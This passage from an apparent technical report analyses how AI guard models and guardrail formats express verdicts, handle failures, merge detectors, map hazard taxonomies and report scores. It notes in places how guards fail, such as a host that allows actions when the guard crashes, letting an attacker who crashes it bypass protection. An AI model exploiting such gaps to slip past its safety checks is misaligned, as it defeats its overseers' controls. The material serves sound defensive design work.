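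Other formats treat a pending approval as a kind of permission. *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026), an Internet-Draft on high-risk agent actions, includes the decision "allow_with_signoff". By contrast, when the deciding program in the AuthZEN standard requires a stronger login, the example response is "false", and the context field lists the required login methods. A careless converter that treats everything beginning with "allow" as true would let Schrock's action proceed without the signature, while the AuthZEN request would only fail. If a format lacks "ask", "deny" is therefore the safer substitute, though it can still stop a lot of legitimate work.

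XACML makes conditional permission safer than AuthZEN does. Under XACML, the enforcing program may permit access only if it can interpret the attached obligations and carry them out. Under AuthZEN, a host that receives "true" with a context it can't interpret may reject the request but doesn't have to.

Other decisions are just as hard to translate. In another example from Joch's documentation, the guard replaces a customer's personal data before the ticket goes out. In a format with only two values, "allow" would send the personal data and "deny" would stop a ticket that needs only a small change. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a decision called "Guide", which cancels an operation and gives the model feedback for another attempt. Translating "Guide" as "deny" would lose the feedback unless the converter moved it to another field.

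Two systems that both support "defer" can still handle it in incompatible ways. AARM defines it as delaying the action until more context is available. The agent might wait, or it might send the missing information and ask again. If the guard needs new information and the agent only waits, nothing happens until a timeout, and the system's designers must decide in advance how to treat that timeout.

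### Failures reported as decisions

A guard can also fail to reach a judgment, and the host still has to handle the item. Gazitt and colleagues separate some failures from decisions. If a whole request fails, the deciding program returns an HTTP error code, the web's usual signal for a problem. The standard describes this code as unrelated to the outcome of any decision.

The separation is lost when a host sends several questions in one request. If the program can't evaluate one of them, that answer defaults to "false". In one of the standard's sample responses, the first of two "false" answers means that the system could not find a resource, and the second means that the user is only a viewer. Only the optional context field explains the difference. A host can also tell the program to stop at the first denial. Since an error counts as a denial, one missing document can prevent the program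 from checking the remaining questions.

Some any-guardrail converters similarly set `valid` to false when they can't read an answer. By default, however, an AARTS host treats an engine's crash, timeout or invalid response as "allow" and logs the failure. The same unreadable answer could therefore lead to a refusal in any-guardrail but permission in AARTS.

There are reasonable arguments for either blocking or allowing actions by default when the guard fails. Blocking can stop all of a company's agents. Allowing keeps people working, but the AARTS draft warns that an attacker who can crash the guard then gets past all of its protection. AARTS lets operators switch to blocking and recommends this where the threat is greater.

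Whether an operator chooses to allow or block when a check fails, the host needs a signal that the failure occurred. It might retry a check that timed out, but repeating a check that found a violation would normally be pointless. If failures are turned into denials, someone who monitors denials for signs of an attack could mistake a broken guard for a wave of violations. If failures are turned into permissions, the same breakdown looks like an unusual drop in violations unless somebody reads the failure log.

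Microsoft's current specification handles failures well. A failure results in "deny", with a reason that begins with `runtime_error`, a prefix that policies must not use in the reasons they give. The host can therefore obey the denial and still recognise the malfunction. XACML goes further by making failure a separate decision, "Indeterminate", and leaves the enforcing program to apply its own rule. One rule that XACML defines is to deny everything except a clear "Permit".

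An incomplete response can also become a decision by accident. AuthZEN requires a decision in every answer, but the response type that the identity company Descope publishes for its AuthZEN service marks that field as optional. A JavaScript condition treats a missing value as false, so the simplest host code would deny access whenever the field was absent.

### Merging by the strictest decision

Several detectors may disagree about the same action. For a single event, AARTS takes the strictest decision, so "deny" overrides "ask" and "ask" overrides "allow". This rule is simple and cautious, but the downside of the extra caution grows with the number of detectors.

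Suppose three detectors each have the 80% recall and 10% false-positive rate of the invented guard in the earlier table, and make their errors independently. The strict rule misses a violation only if all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. It lets an acceptable message through only if all three pass it, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 72.9%. The table compares the strict rule with two others.

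| Rule for blocking | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 80% | 10% |
| Any of the three denies (strict) | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| At least two deny (majority) | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| All three deny (permissive) | 51.2% | 0.1% |

The strict rule catches almost every violation but blocks more than a quarter of acceptable messages. In this example, the majority rule catches more violations than a single detector and blocks fewer acceptable messages. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so the differences between the rules would usually be smaller.

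A merged "deny" also hides how many detectors flagged the message. If 70 of every 1,000 messages break the policy, as in the earlier table, a message that exactly one of the three detectors flags has about a 3% chance of being a violation, while one that all three flag has about a 97% chance. The strict rule blocks both, although a moderator would have good reason to release the first.

Merging verdicts can hide what each detector found, as well as the fact that they disagreed. An AARTS verdict holds only one category, one severity and one source. Suppose one detector returns "ask" because a command contains a password, and another returns "deny" because the command contacts a suspicious website. The merged decision is "deny", but the draft doesn't specify which category to report. If the engine keeps the category from the denial, the user learns about the website but not the exposed password.

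AARTS reverses the rule when several separate programs are registered at the same checkpoint. By default, the host blocks only if all of them return "deny". This is meant to keep a newly added program from unexpectedly stopping people's work, and users can choose a strict or majority rule instead. But the default applies to logging and analytics programs as well as security engines. Read literally, it lets a logging tool that always returns "allow" override a security engine's denial. A crashed engine could have the same effect, because its failure also counts as "allow". The draft recommends that hosts log each program's decision, which would at least preserve a record of the disagreement.

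When there are more decisions to choose from, it is less clear which is strictest. For example, redacting a message changes it without delay, while asking a person to review it causes a delay but may leave it unchanged. Joch gives any denial priority and combines modifications in the order the operator declared. XACML lets policy writers choose among several combining rules, including one under which any "Permit" wins. This takes more work to configure than a fixed order, but it lets a hospital prioritize emergency access and a bank prioritize refusals.

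### The case for a two-valued decision

These complications make a simple "allow" or "deny" attractive. In the end, a tool call either runs or doesn't, and every other decision leads to one of those results. "Ask" and "defer" are temporary. "Warn" is "allow" with a note, while "modify" stops the original action and lets a different one proceed. Hosts also have less room to interpret a decision differently when there are only two values. In an Internet-Draft on governing agents, Zagarella (2026) accepts that a binary decision is adequate for "uniform allow/deny gating", though not for everything such systems need.

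The argument is right about the moment of enforcement. But a verdict arrives earlier, when the host may still have time to ask a manager, remove a phone number or fetch a missing fact, any of which can change the final result. A host that receives only "deny" for the outside email has no reason to contact the manager who could have approved it.

A format can keep a two-valued decision and still preserve these options if it adds a second field for the next step. The guard would choose whichever decision is safer for a host that reads only the decision. The outside email would get "deny" and a note that a manager can approve it. The analyst's request would get "allow", with violent threats recorded as the finding. The teenager's message would get "allow" and a request for prompt review. A host that ignored the second field would still hold back the email and answer the teenager, but no staff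 member would see the teenager's conversation. The app's operator should therefore check before launch that requests for review reach someone.

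## Fixed hazard categories and translation between them

The finding in a verdict is usually a hazard category from a fixed list. The guard's developer chose the list and defined each category, often with examples and exceptions. The verdict contains only the category's name or code, so a host has to look up the definition to determine what the category covers. A host that uses two guards also has to work out how their lists correspond.

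### What a category code leaves out

Even one guard's codes can have more than one definition. In Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the model's official description, the code S6 ("Specialized Advice") covers financial, medical and legal advice, as well as statements that dangerous activities or objects are safe. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which provides definitions to paste into the guard's prompt, leaves out the part about danger. A chatbot that calls a rooftop jump safe violates S6 only under the first definition. Developers can also rewrite the definitions. If a developer narrows S11 ("Suicide & Self-Harm") to cover only suicide methods, the guard still reports a match as "S11".

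Exceptions disappear in the same way. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents MLCommons's benchmark for chatbot safety, whose definitions state what is acceptable as well as what isn't. They allow medical advice if it comes with a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. Neither of Meta's definitions of S6 has this exception. If the nurses' service states the toxic amount of the painkiller and adds such a disclaimer, the reply is acceptable under AILuminate's specialized advice category but violates Llama Guard's category of the same name.

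Definitions also change over time. Llama Guard's first 13 codes follow an early MLCommons taxonomy, and *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) describes a list of that length. AILuminate has 12 categories because elections are now part of specialized advice. Llama Guard's S13 ("Elections") prohibits false information about how to vote. AILuminate requires electoral advice to have a disclaimer, and human annotators are instructed to ignore whether the advice is true. A correct polling time without a disclaimer is therefore acceptable under S13 but not under AILuminate, and the reverse is true of a wrong time with a disclaimer, so a converter that only renamed S13 would get both cases wrong.

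Categories also overlap. Llama Guard's definitions put hate-motivated assault under violent crimes, hate-motivated threats under non-violent crimes, and demeaning remarks under hate. An answer to the painkiller question could fall under S11 because it might enable self-harm, and under S6 because it is medical advice. Llama Guard can return both codes, but a format that holds only one category, such as AARTS, forces a choice. That choice could affect what the teenagers' app does next, since S11 might trigger a crisis line and S6 only a disclaimer. AILuminate avoids the problem by having annotators judge only whether a response is unacceptable under any category. These labels are enough to calculate a failure rate, but not to check whether a guard picked the right category.

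Finally, a code doesn't identify which clause of the host's policy a message broke. The teenagers' app has a rule against giving overdose amounts, but "S11" could also refer to a message that encourages an eating disorder. A moderator who sees only the code has to reread the message to find out which rule it broke.

### Three taxonomies side by side

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team that use nine hazard categories. Microsoft's Azure content filter has four: hate, sexual, violence and self-harm. The table lists Llama Guard 3's codes and the nearest category in each of the other taxonomies, judged by the published definitions.

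| Llama Guard 3 | Nearest in Qwen3Guard | Nearest in Azure |
|---|---|---|
| S1 Violent Crimes | Violent | Violence |
| S2 Non-Violent Crimes | Non-violent Illegal Acts | Violence, for threats and weapons only |
| S3 Sex-Related Crimes | Sexual Content or Sexual Acts | Sexual |
| S4 Child Sexual Exploitation | Sexual Content or Sexual Acts | Sexual |
| S5 Defamation | Unethical Acts | None |
| S6 Specialized Advice | Suicide & Self-Harm, for dangerous activities only | None |
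| S7 Privacy | Personally Identifiable Information | None |
| S8 Intellectual Property | Copyright Violation | None |
| S9 Indiscriminate Weapons | Violent | Violence |
| S10 Hate | Unethical Acts | Hate |
| S11 Suicide & Self-Harm | Suicide & Self-Harm | Self-harm |
| S12 Sexual Content | Sexual Content or Sexual Acts | Sexual |
| S13 Elections | Politically Sensitive Topics, in part | None |
| S14 Code Interpreter Abuse | Non-violent Illegal Acts, if it counts as hacking | None |
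| None | Jailbreak (user messages only) | None |

A short list can merge harms that call for very different responses. Microsoft's sexual category includes both pornography and child exploitation. A service for adults might allow pornography and report child exploitation to the police, but it can't tell from the category alone which one was flagged. Qwen3Guard's "Unethical Acts" similarly combines hate speech, insults, defamation and extremism.

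The taxonomies also classify different kinds of things. Most categories describe a harm, but Qwen3Guard's "Jailbreak" describes a method, an attempt to override the model's instructions. A user might use a jailbreak to learn how to build a bomb, and if a format allows only one category, the converter has to drop either the method or the harm.

### A crosswalk for the painkiller question

A crosswalk is a table that translates the categories of one taxonomy into those of another. It is more useful if it also shows how good each match is. W3C's *SKOS Simple Knowledge Organization System Reference* (2009), a web standard for linking classification schemes, provides five relations for this purpose:

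- exactMatch: the two concepts are interchangeable across a wide range of uses.
- closeMatch: they are similar enough to be interchangeable in some uses.
- broadMatch: the target is broader than the source.
- narrowMatch: the target is narrower than the source.
- relatedMatch: they are associated in some other way.

The crosswalk below starts from the two Llama Guard categories that could apply to the painkiller question, plus two that many lists lack. "Overlapping" stands for the SKOS relations closeMatch or relatedMatch. SKOS has no relation for a missing counterpart, so the crosswalk adds "absent".

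| Llama Guard 3 | AILuminate | Qwen3Guard | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| S11 Suicide & Self-Harm | Exact: Suicide and Self-Harm | Broader: Suicide & Self-Harm also covers dangerous activities | Broader: Self-harm also covers bullying |
| S6 Specialized Advice | Overlapping: Specialized Advice adds elections and exempts advice with a disclaimer | Overlapping: Suicide & Self-Harm, for dangerous activities only | Absent |
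| S5 Defamation | Exact: Defamation | Broader: Unethical Acts | Absent |
| S8 Intellectual Property | Exact: Intellectual Property | Narrower: Copyright Violation | Absent |

Matching categories by name would have missed most of these differences. Qwen3Guard's self-harm category has the same name as Llama Guard's, but it includes encouragement of "dangerous activities that could lead to serious injury or death". AILuminate explicitly allows responses that encourage extreme sports. If a converter treated the two categories as equivalent, a response that encourages free climbing could be counted in a report on suicide risk.

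The relation also determines what software can safely do with a match. Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates* gives the example of a program that may merge two entries if they match exactly but not if they match only closely. A safety dashboard could apply the same rule by combining Llama Guard's and AILuminate's defamation counts while keeping Qwen3Guard's "Unethical Acts" count separate.

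Some of the judgments in the table are debatable. For instance, calling Qwen3Guard's self-harm category broader assumes that it covers eating disorders, which Llama Guard's definition mentions but Qwen3Guard's doesn't. Unlike SKOS, SSSOM, a standard that Mapping Commons documents, lets whoever builds a crosswalk record where each link came from and how confident they are in it. Someone who finds a strange category in a report could then check whether a person compared the definitions or a program matched the names.

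### Translating there and back

Suppose Llama Guard flags an answer to the painkiller question only as specialized advice. A converter translates the finding into Qwen3Guard's taxonomy as "Suicide & Self-Harm", and a second converter translates that back into Llama Guard's codes as S11, the code for suicide and self-harm. The two translations have changed a finding about medical advice into one about self-harm, even though each converter chose the closest category available.

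When categories are translated from one taxonomy into another and back, they can all return unchanged only if no two are translated into the same category. Azure has four categories, so at most four of Llama Guard's 14 codes can return unchanged after translation into Azure's categories and back. Qwen3Guard can assign eight categories to a response, because its "Jailbreak" category applies only to user messages, so at most eight codes can return unchanged in that case.

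A converter can instead return every category that might be right. W3C defines narrowMatch as the inverse of broadMatch, so if defamation and hate both have "Unethical Acts" as a broader match, the reverse crosswalk lists both as narrower matches. The result then includes the original category, along with others that the guard never flagged.

Llama Stack's *Add moderations create api*, a patch of 6 August 2025 to Meta's toolkit for building AI applications, let programs written for OpenAI's moderation service use Llama Guard instead. Its table linked each OpenAI category to one or more Llama Guard categories, and the converter used the table in reverse to translate Llama Guard's flags into OpenAI categories. Because the table linked OpenAI's "self-harm/instructions" to both self-harm and specialized advice, the converter would also report instructions for self-harm if Llama Guard flagged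 a chatbot's tax tip as specialized advice.

"Harassment" had a worse match. OpenAI's *Moderations* defines it as harassing language towards any target, but the table linked it only to child exploitation, so the converter could report harassment only when Llama Guard had found child exploitation. An operator's chart of harassment over time would have shown detections of child exploitation, a much more serious harm.

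Translating these results back with the same table would have added more errors. A single correct finding of violent crime became five OpenAI categories, including "hate/threatening" and "illicit/violent". Those five would have translated back to violent crimes, child exploitation, hate and indiscriminate weapons, and the last three would have been false.

The patch kept Llama Guard's original codes in a separate metadata field, so a careful developer could ignore the translation. By 15 August the project had removed the translation table. Llama Stack's *Change moderations api response to Provider returned categories* explains that the service would return each provider's own categories and lose compatibility with OpenAI's format. Programs that expected OpenAI's 13 categories would need new code, but they would no longer receive findings that Llama Guard hadn't made.

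### Harms that are not on the list

When a guard has no category for a harm, its verdict usually looks the same as a finding of safety. If a chatbot falsely accuses a living person of theft or reproduces a copyrighted novel, Azure's content filter might correctly report no hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm, and the host would receive a pass. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* offers a separate detector for protected material, but the four-category verdict doesn't show whether the operator has turned it on. The 13 categories listed in *OpenAI Moderation* include neither defamation nor copyright.

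The GuardSet-X benchmark (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), first called *POLY-GUARD*, provides evidence of such gaps. (*PolyGuard* is a separate project, a multilingual guard model that uses the same 14 codes as Llama Guard.) Kang and colleagues wanted a taxonomy based on rules that organisations actually apply. Their software agent searched the web for policies and worked through each document from its table of contents. GPT-4o then extracted individual rules, refined them and grouped them into risk categories.

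This process produced over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents. The categories and rules cover eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. Language models wrote examples that break each rule and similar examples that comply with it. The result is far more detailed than the lists above, but most of the policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

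Microsoft's Azure service caught none of the violations in the finance examples and 0.3% of those in the law examples. OpenAI's older text moderation service caught none in either domain. These domains include harms, such as money laundering and forged evidence, that don't clearly fit any of Azure's four categories. A bank that used only Azure's filter might see very few flags and conclude that its chatbot rarely broke the rules.

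Performance also varies within a single domain. On rules from Instagram, the average F1 across all 19 guards was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. All three taxonomies in the earlier table cover hate, but none has a category for pretending to be someone else, though some cases would count as fraud. Limited coverage is a plausible cause, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from those of missing training data or harder examples.

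A fixed list can be expanded, and newer guards cover more hazards. On the Instagram rules, F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 with the first Llama Guard to 0.692 with the fourth. F1 for hate speech fell slightly between the third and fourth versions, from 0.777 to 0.734, so wider coverage may have weakened performance on a familiar category.

A longer list can cause hazard flags to be lost if the host's software doesn't recognise the new codes. Llama Stack's converter treats a reply with an unknown code as safe and logs a warning. If a guard returned "unsafe" with S1 (violent crimes) and a new code S15, the host would receive no flag, even for S1. Removing the OpenAI table didn't change this. Any-guardrail handles this case better. According to *Llama Guard*, it keeps the unknown code without a description and still fails the message.

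A format could make gaps visible by listing the categories that the guard checked. The result for the defamation example would then be "pass; checked for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm". XACML similarly uses "NotApplicable" when no policy covers a request. The list would still not show how well the guard detects each category. Meta notes, for instance, that the smallest Llama Guard 3 model was not optimised for code interpreter abuse.

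### Guards that read a written policy

Another way to close the gaps is to let each host write its own rules. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) present a guard from the gaming company Roblox. They argue that no fixed taxonomy suits every product, since content about dating may be fine in an app for adults but not in one for minors. Roblox's own taxonomy has 25 categories, including "Paid Random Items" and "Directing Users Off-Platform", which a general list would be unlikely to contain.

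To make the guard adaptable, Nandwana and colleagues trained it on datasets with different taxonomies and kept each dataset's original labels. Converting the labels to one taxonomy would have introduced the translation errors described above into the training data. They also varied the order in which the training examples presented the reasoning, the label and the category, so the model would not depend on one output format.

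OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard goes further, since its only taxonomy is the customer's written policy. But any-guardrail reduces each of the model's findings to "policy_violation", the only category in *gpt-oss-safeguard*. Even if the teenagers' app has a policy with 20 rules, a request for an overdose amount and a casino advertisement get the same category.

Even when the model's written reasoning names the rule, a program that counts violations by rule would have to extract it from free text. The operator could instead run a separate check for each rule and record which one failed, but 20 rules would then require 20 calls to the model for each message. Numbering the rules and having the guard return the number in a separate field would take fewer calls, but it would require a change to the converter.

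### The case for fixed lists

With a fixed list, developers know which harms to collect training examples for and can check whether they have enough of each, which is harder with custom policies. AILuminate's official test set has 1,000 prompts for each of its 12 categories. Roblox's evaluation set, by contrast, has 2,872 examples, of which 1,980 contain no violation, two concern paid random items and one concerns intellectual property. When a category has only one example, a guard's measured recall on it can only be 0% or 100%. Roblox could collect more examples, but a company with an unusual rule of its own couldn't draw on anyone else's data.

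Shared categories also make results from different organisations easier to compare. Meta argues for an industry standard partly because a guard tends to do better on tests whose policy matches its own. Ghosh and colleagues hope that their taxonomy will give companies and regulators a common language for minimum safety requirements, and argue that it must be simple to gain wide acceptance. The taxonomy also allows for some differences between products, because an operator can leave out sexual content or specialized advice where these aren't a hazard.

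Fixed lists also make counts more useful. If S11 findings at the teenagers' app rise from 40 to 90 per 10,000 messages in a month, the operator has a reason to investigate. A similar rise in "policy_violation" could come from casino advertisements, and totals across companies would combine violations of unrelated rules. A regulator who wants to know whether chatbots are giving out more self-harm instructions needs at least one category that means the same thing everywhere.

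These are good reasons to keep a short common list, but not to make it the only record of what the guard found. A verdict on the painkiller question could contain "self-harm" for the common count, the guard's original code with the version of its definitions, and the number of the app's rule against overdose amounts. The code, version and rule number would add only a few characters, and a moderator could find the rule without guessing what "self-harm" meant.

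## Severity, probability and disagreement in a single score

A hazard category records what kind of harm a guard found. Many formats add a score, which may be higher for one message than another because the harm would be graver, because the guard assigns a higher probability to its finding, or because more people would object. Readers can't tell from a single number which of these made it high.

### Three quantities behind one number

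Severity, probability and disagreement can each be high while the other two are low. Severity is how bad the harm would be if the finding were right. Probability is how likely the finding is to be right under a given policy. Disagreement is how much reasonable people or policies differ about whether the item is a violation.

| Item and finding | Severity | Probability | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
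| A user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. Finding: a plan to make poison gas | High | Low | Low |
| A user posts the same advertisement for phone cases 20 times. Finding: spam | Low | High | Low |
| A comedy site whose policy allows crude jokes receives a mild one. Finding: a policy violation | Low | Low | High |

Nearly every service would answer the question about cleaners. The joke clearly complies with the comedy site's policy, so the finding is almost certainly wrong there, but many other services would remove the joke.

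The three quantities call for different responses. If the probability is uncertain, the host can look for more evidence, such as by asking the user a question. More evidence doesn't help when policies differ, because someone has to choose a rule. Severity affects how much effort the host should put into resolving either problem.

Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected harm, which is useful for some decisions but discards both original numbers. A 1% chance of a harm of size 500 and a certain harm of size 5 both score 5. A host could reasonably hide the second item automatically and send the first to a trained person for review, but it can't tell them apart if it receives only the score.

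### Separate fields in emergency alerts

Public warning systems faced a similar problem before AI guards did. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) defines a shared format for warnings about floods, fires and other emergencies. With this format, one message can activate many kinds of warning system, and officials can compare warnings from different sources. Every description of an event must include three separate values.

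| Field | What it describes | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| urgency | Time available to prepare | Immediate, Expected (within the next hour), Future, Past, Unknown |
| severity | Intensity of the impact | Extreme, Severe, Moderate, Minor, Unknown |
| certainty | Confidence in the observation or prediction | Observed, Likely (above about 50%), Possible (about 50% or less), Unlikely (about 0), Unknown |

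A receiving system can set a separate minimum for each field, so a siren network might respond only to events that are both severe and likely, while a website lists everything. One alert can also contain several descriptions, which lets a forecaster report a likely moderate flood and a possible extreme one instead of an average that describes neither.

The format can require these fields without forcing anyone to guess, because it accepts "Unknown" as a value. A safety format could also require a probability and accept "Unknown" for guards that don't report one.

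The painkiller question on the teenagers' app would fit these fields quite well. Its severity is extreme and its certainty is "Possible" at most. The urgency field would distinguish a teenager who has just swallowed the tablets from one who talks about taking them someday.

The alerting format has no field for disagreement, and it probably doesn't need one, because when forecasters disagree about whether a river will flood, everyone knows by the next day who was right. Disagreements about whether a crude joke was acceptable can't be settled by waiting for a later event.

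### How any-guardrail fills its score field

GuardrailOutput has one top-level score, which runs from about 0 to 1. Mozilla.ai's page *Qwen3Guard* calls this scale "the canonical risk axis". The library's converters put quite different quantities on it.

| Guard | How the converter sets the score | What the number expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | Highest of four severity ratings, or their average, divided by 7 | Severity |
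| OpenAI's moderation service | Largest of 13 category scores | Probability |
| Qwen3Guard | Safe = 0, Controversial = 0.5, Unsafe = 1 | A label whose middle value means that context or policy matters |
| Llama Guard | Left empty | Nothing |

A score of about 0.5 could therefore mean moderate harm, an even chance of a violation, or an item that policies treat differently. If a moderator sorts flags from several guards by score, the order has no clear meaning.

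Taking the largest score loses information even when every score is a probability. Suppose three categories of harm each get 0.4. If the harms are independent, the chance that at least one is present is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If they always occur together, the chance is 40%. The converter reports 0.4 in both cases, which is the lowest the overall probability could be.

The largest score also doesn't reflect severity. If "harassment" scores 0.6 and "sexual/minors" scores 0.4, the top-level score comes from harassment, although most operators would want to check for child exploitation first. OpenAI's own guardrails library returns the category scores side by side and leaves the host to combine them. Any-guardrail also keeps these scores in its category list, so a host can ignore the top-level number.

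According to *Types*, each category entry has separate fields for score and severity, but the Azure converter fills both from the same rating. The format has no field for disagreement, and Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label goes into the `extra` field under the name "severity".

### Cut-offs on a converted score

A developer who uses several guards may want one rule for all of them, such as "block at 0.5 or above". *Azure Content Safety* gives severity 2 as the default threshold, so the converter sets `valid` to false for a text with that rating. But the text's score is 2 ÷ 7, or 0.29, so it passes the developer's rule. Severity 3 becomes 0.43 and also passes, so the rule blocks only ratings of 4 or higher.

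The developer could lower the cut-off for Azure to match the default, but a cut-off rounded to 0.29 would still let severity 2 through, because its score is 0.2857.

Alirion converts the same ratings differently. It translates Azure's severity 2 into 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and recommends blocking at 5. A text that Azure rates 2 therefore passes by default in Alirion's format, although it fails by default in any-guardrail. Alirion's scale is also finer than Azure's. An Azure rating of 6 can become anything from 8 to 10, and the difference between an 8 and a 10 may not reflect any difference Azure measured.

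With Qwen3Guard, a threshold of 0.5 equals the score for "Controversial", so the result depends on whether the code tests for "at least 0.5" or "more than 0.5". Mozilla.ai's converters differ. The Azure converter flags a category when its severity reaches the threshold, while *OpenAI Moderation* describes a rule that applies only when a score exceeds it. A developer who copied the Azure rule would block every message rated "Controversial", while copying the other rule would let them all through.

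A Python program that compares *Llama Guard*'s empty score with 0.5 stops with an error. Replacing empty scores with 0 prevents the error, but then every message that Llama Guard calls unsafe will pass.

Averaging causes a different problem. With the default threshold, a text that is harmful in only one category cannot fail on its ratings, even with the highest rating of 7, as in the earlier violence example. A text with a mild 2 in all four categories does fail. The average therefore measures how many kinds of harm a text contains at least as much as how severe they are.

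### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard is unusual in having a label, "controversial", for items on which policies differ. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines it as content "whose harmfulness may be context-dependent or subject to disagreement across different applications". A host can count these items as unsafe under a strict reading or safe under a loose one.

Few of the Qwen team's 1.19 million training examples had this label, so the team had to create more. It had noticed that the mix of examples changes how tolerant a guard becomes. When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the guard reclassified some borderline items from unsafe to safe. The team used this effect as follows:

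1. It split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. On half A, it trained models with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, to get one strict model and one loose model.
3. It had both models label half B, and marked an item "controversial" if their labels conflicted.
4. It repeated the process with the halves reversed, so that no model labelled the data it had learned from.

The technical report's account of step 2 states that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but then describes the strict model as the one that received them. The first statement fits the experiment, so the second is probably a slip.

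The team then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct labelling errors, which raised average F1 by about 0.5 to 1 point. The table shows the finished 8B (8-billion-parameter) model's F1 scores, as percentages, on seven sets of English prompts.

| Test set | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
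| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |

The strict reading is 15.4 points better on Aegis, and the loose reading is 12.5 points better on OpenAI's set. Both columns use the same model and verdicts, so the difference comes entirely from how the reader treats the middle label. A converter that turned "controversial" into "unsafe" for everyone would help a host with a policy like Aegis's and hurt one with a policy like OpenAI's.

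The two readings usually differ less when the model judges responses than when it judges prompts. The largest gap among the seven English response sets is 6.3 points. The Qwen team suggests that policies differ more on prompts because some services block any risky request, while others let it through and rely on the main model to answer safely.

The team also trained a 4B model without the extra label. Its F1 averages 85.8 across the seven prompt sets. The version with the label averages 85.6 under the strict reading and 85.1 under the loose one, so a host that always used the same reading would gain nothing from the label. If the host could choose the better reading for each set, the average would rise to 89.4. Most of that gain comes from ToxicChat and OpenAI's set, which have more permissive criteria.

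This is good evidence for sending the third label to the host, because the benefit appears only when the reader can choose. It also means the technical report's headline average of 90.0 for the 8B model needs care, because that figure uses whichever reading scored better on each test. With either reading used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of the rival guard PolyGuard. Choosing between readings is reasonable, since an operator usually knows its own policy and can test both on a sample of its messages, but it must choose before seeing the final results.

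The method doesn't measure disagreement between people, however. Its strict and loose models learn from the same labels, so they conflict mainly on items near the boundary between safe and unsafe. If services disagreed sharply about dating advice but the training data consistently labeled it safe, both models would probably classify it as safe, and it would not be marked "controversial". A harmless but confusingly worded message might get that label. The label therefore partly reflects uncertainty, even though its definition refers to context and policy.

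Any-guardrail uses the strict reading by default. In Mozilla.ai's benchmark results for the converter, Qwen3Guard has a false-positive rate of 81.4% on OR-Bench's harmless prompts. The rate is based only on how often `valid` was false, so it doesn't separate the prompts the model labeled controversial from those it labeled unsafe. An operator would have to rerun the test to find out whether the loose reading would help.

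### Confidence as a measure of severity

In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested whether the probability that a guard gives to the word "unsafe" can be used as a measure of severity. They defined four levels of severity for harmful responses in each of 11 topics. For a question about building a bomb, the levels range from a general discussion of the subject to instructions that someone could act on, with links for obtaining materials.

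The probability of "unsafe" was only weakly related to severity. For Llama Guard 3, it averaged above 0.9 at all four severity levels. Yin and colleagues also looked at 279 questions with several responses of different severity. For 56 of these questions, Llama Guard 3's probabilities put the responses in the wrong order. BingoGuard, which they had trained to predict severity as a separate task, put the responses in the wrong order for 80 questions when they used its probability of "unsafe" in the same way.

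This is not necessarily a fault in the guards, because an obvious violation should get a high probability even if it is mild. The mistake is to treat that probability as a measure of severity. When Yin and colleagues had BingoGuard predict the severity level directly, it did much better, with an average F1 of 78.4% across the levels.

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well guard models work for platforms that accept different levels of severity. Their test set has five tiers of severity, from benign to extreme. A strict platform accepts only the benign tier, a moderate one also accepts the low tier, and a loose one accepts everything below the high tier. For each platform, they used a separate set of examples to choose the best threshold on each guard's probability of "unsafe". Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was still 19.2% lower for the loose platform than for the strict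 one.

Part of that drop may come from the test's mix of items. Half the items are benign and the other four tiers are equally common, so 50% of the items are violations for the strict platform but only 25% for the loose one. For a guard with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate on both platforms, F1 would fall from 0.84 to 0.76 for this reason alone. The rest is consistent with what Yin and colleagues found, since moving a confidence threshold doesn't reliably separate mild harms from grave ones.

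Ding and colleagues' solution is FlexGuard, a guard that returns a hazard category and a severity score from 0 to 100. A strict platform can block content that scores 20 or higher, a moderate one 40 or higher, and a loose one 60 or higher. To train FlexGuard, they had a language model score examples according to written criteria, then rescaled each score to fit the example's existing safe or unsafe label. The rescaling removes some clear errors but also builds the original dataset's policy into the score.

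An adjustable threshold can satisfy different policies only if those policies rank items in the same order. Suppose the nurses' service allows questions about toxic doses but blocks patients' names, while the teenagers' app blocks the doses and lets users mention a friend's name. The service needs names to score higher than doses and the app needs the reverse, so no single score can work for both, whatever thresholds they choose. Separate scores for self-harm and privacy would solve this, because each host could set a threshold for each category.

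### Measured calibration

The usual measure of a guard's calibration is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts N verdicts into bands by confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct verdicts:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| ÷ N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

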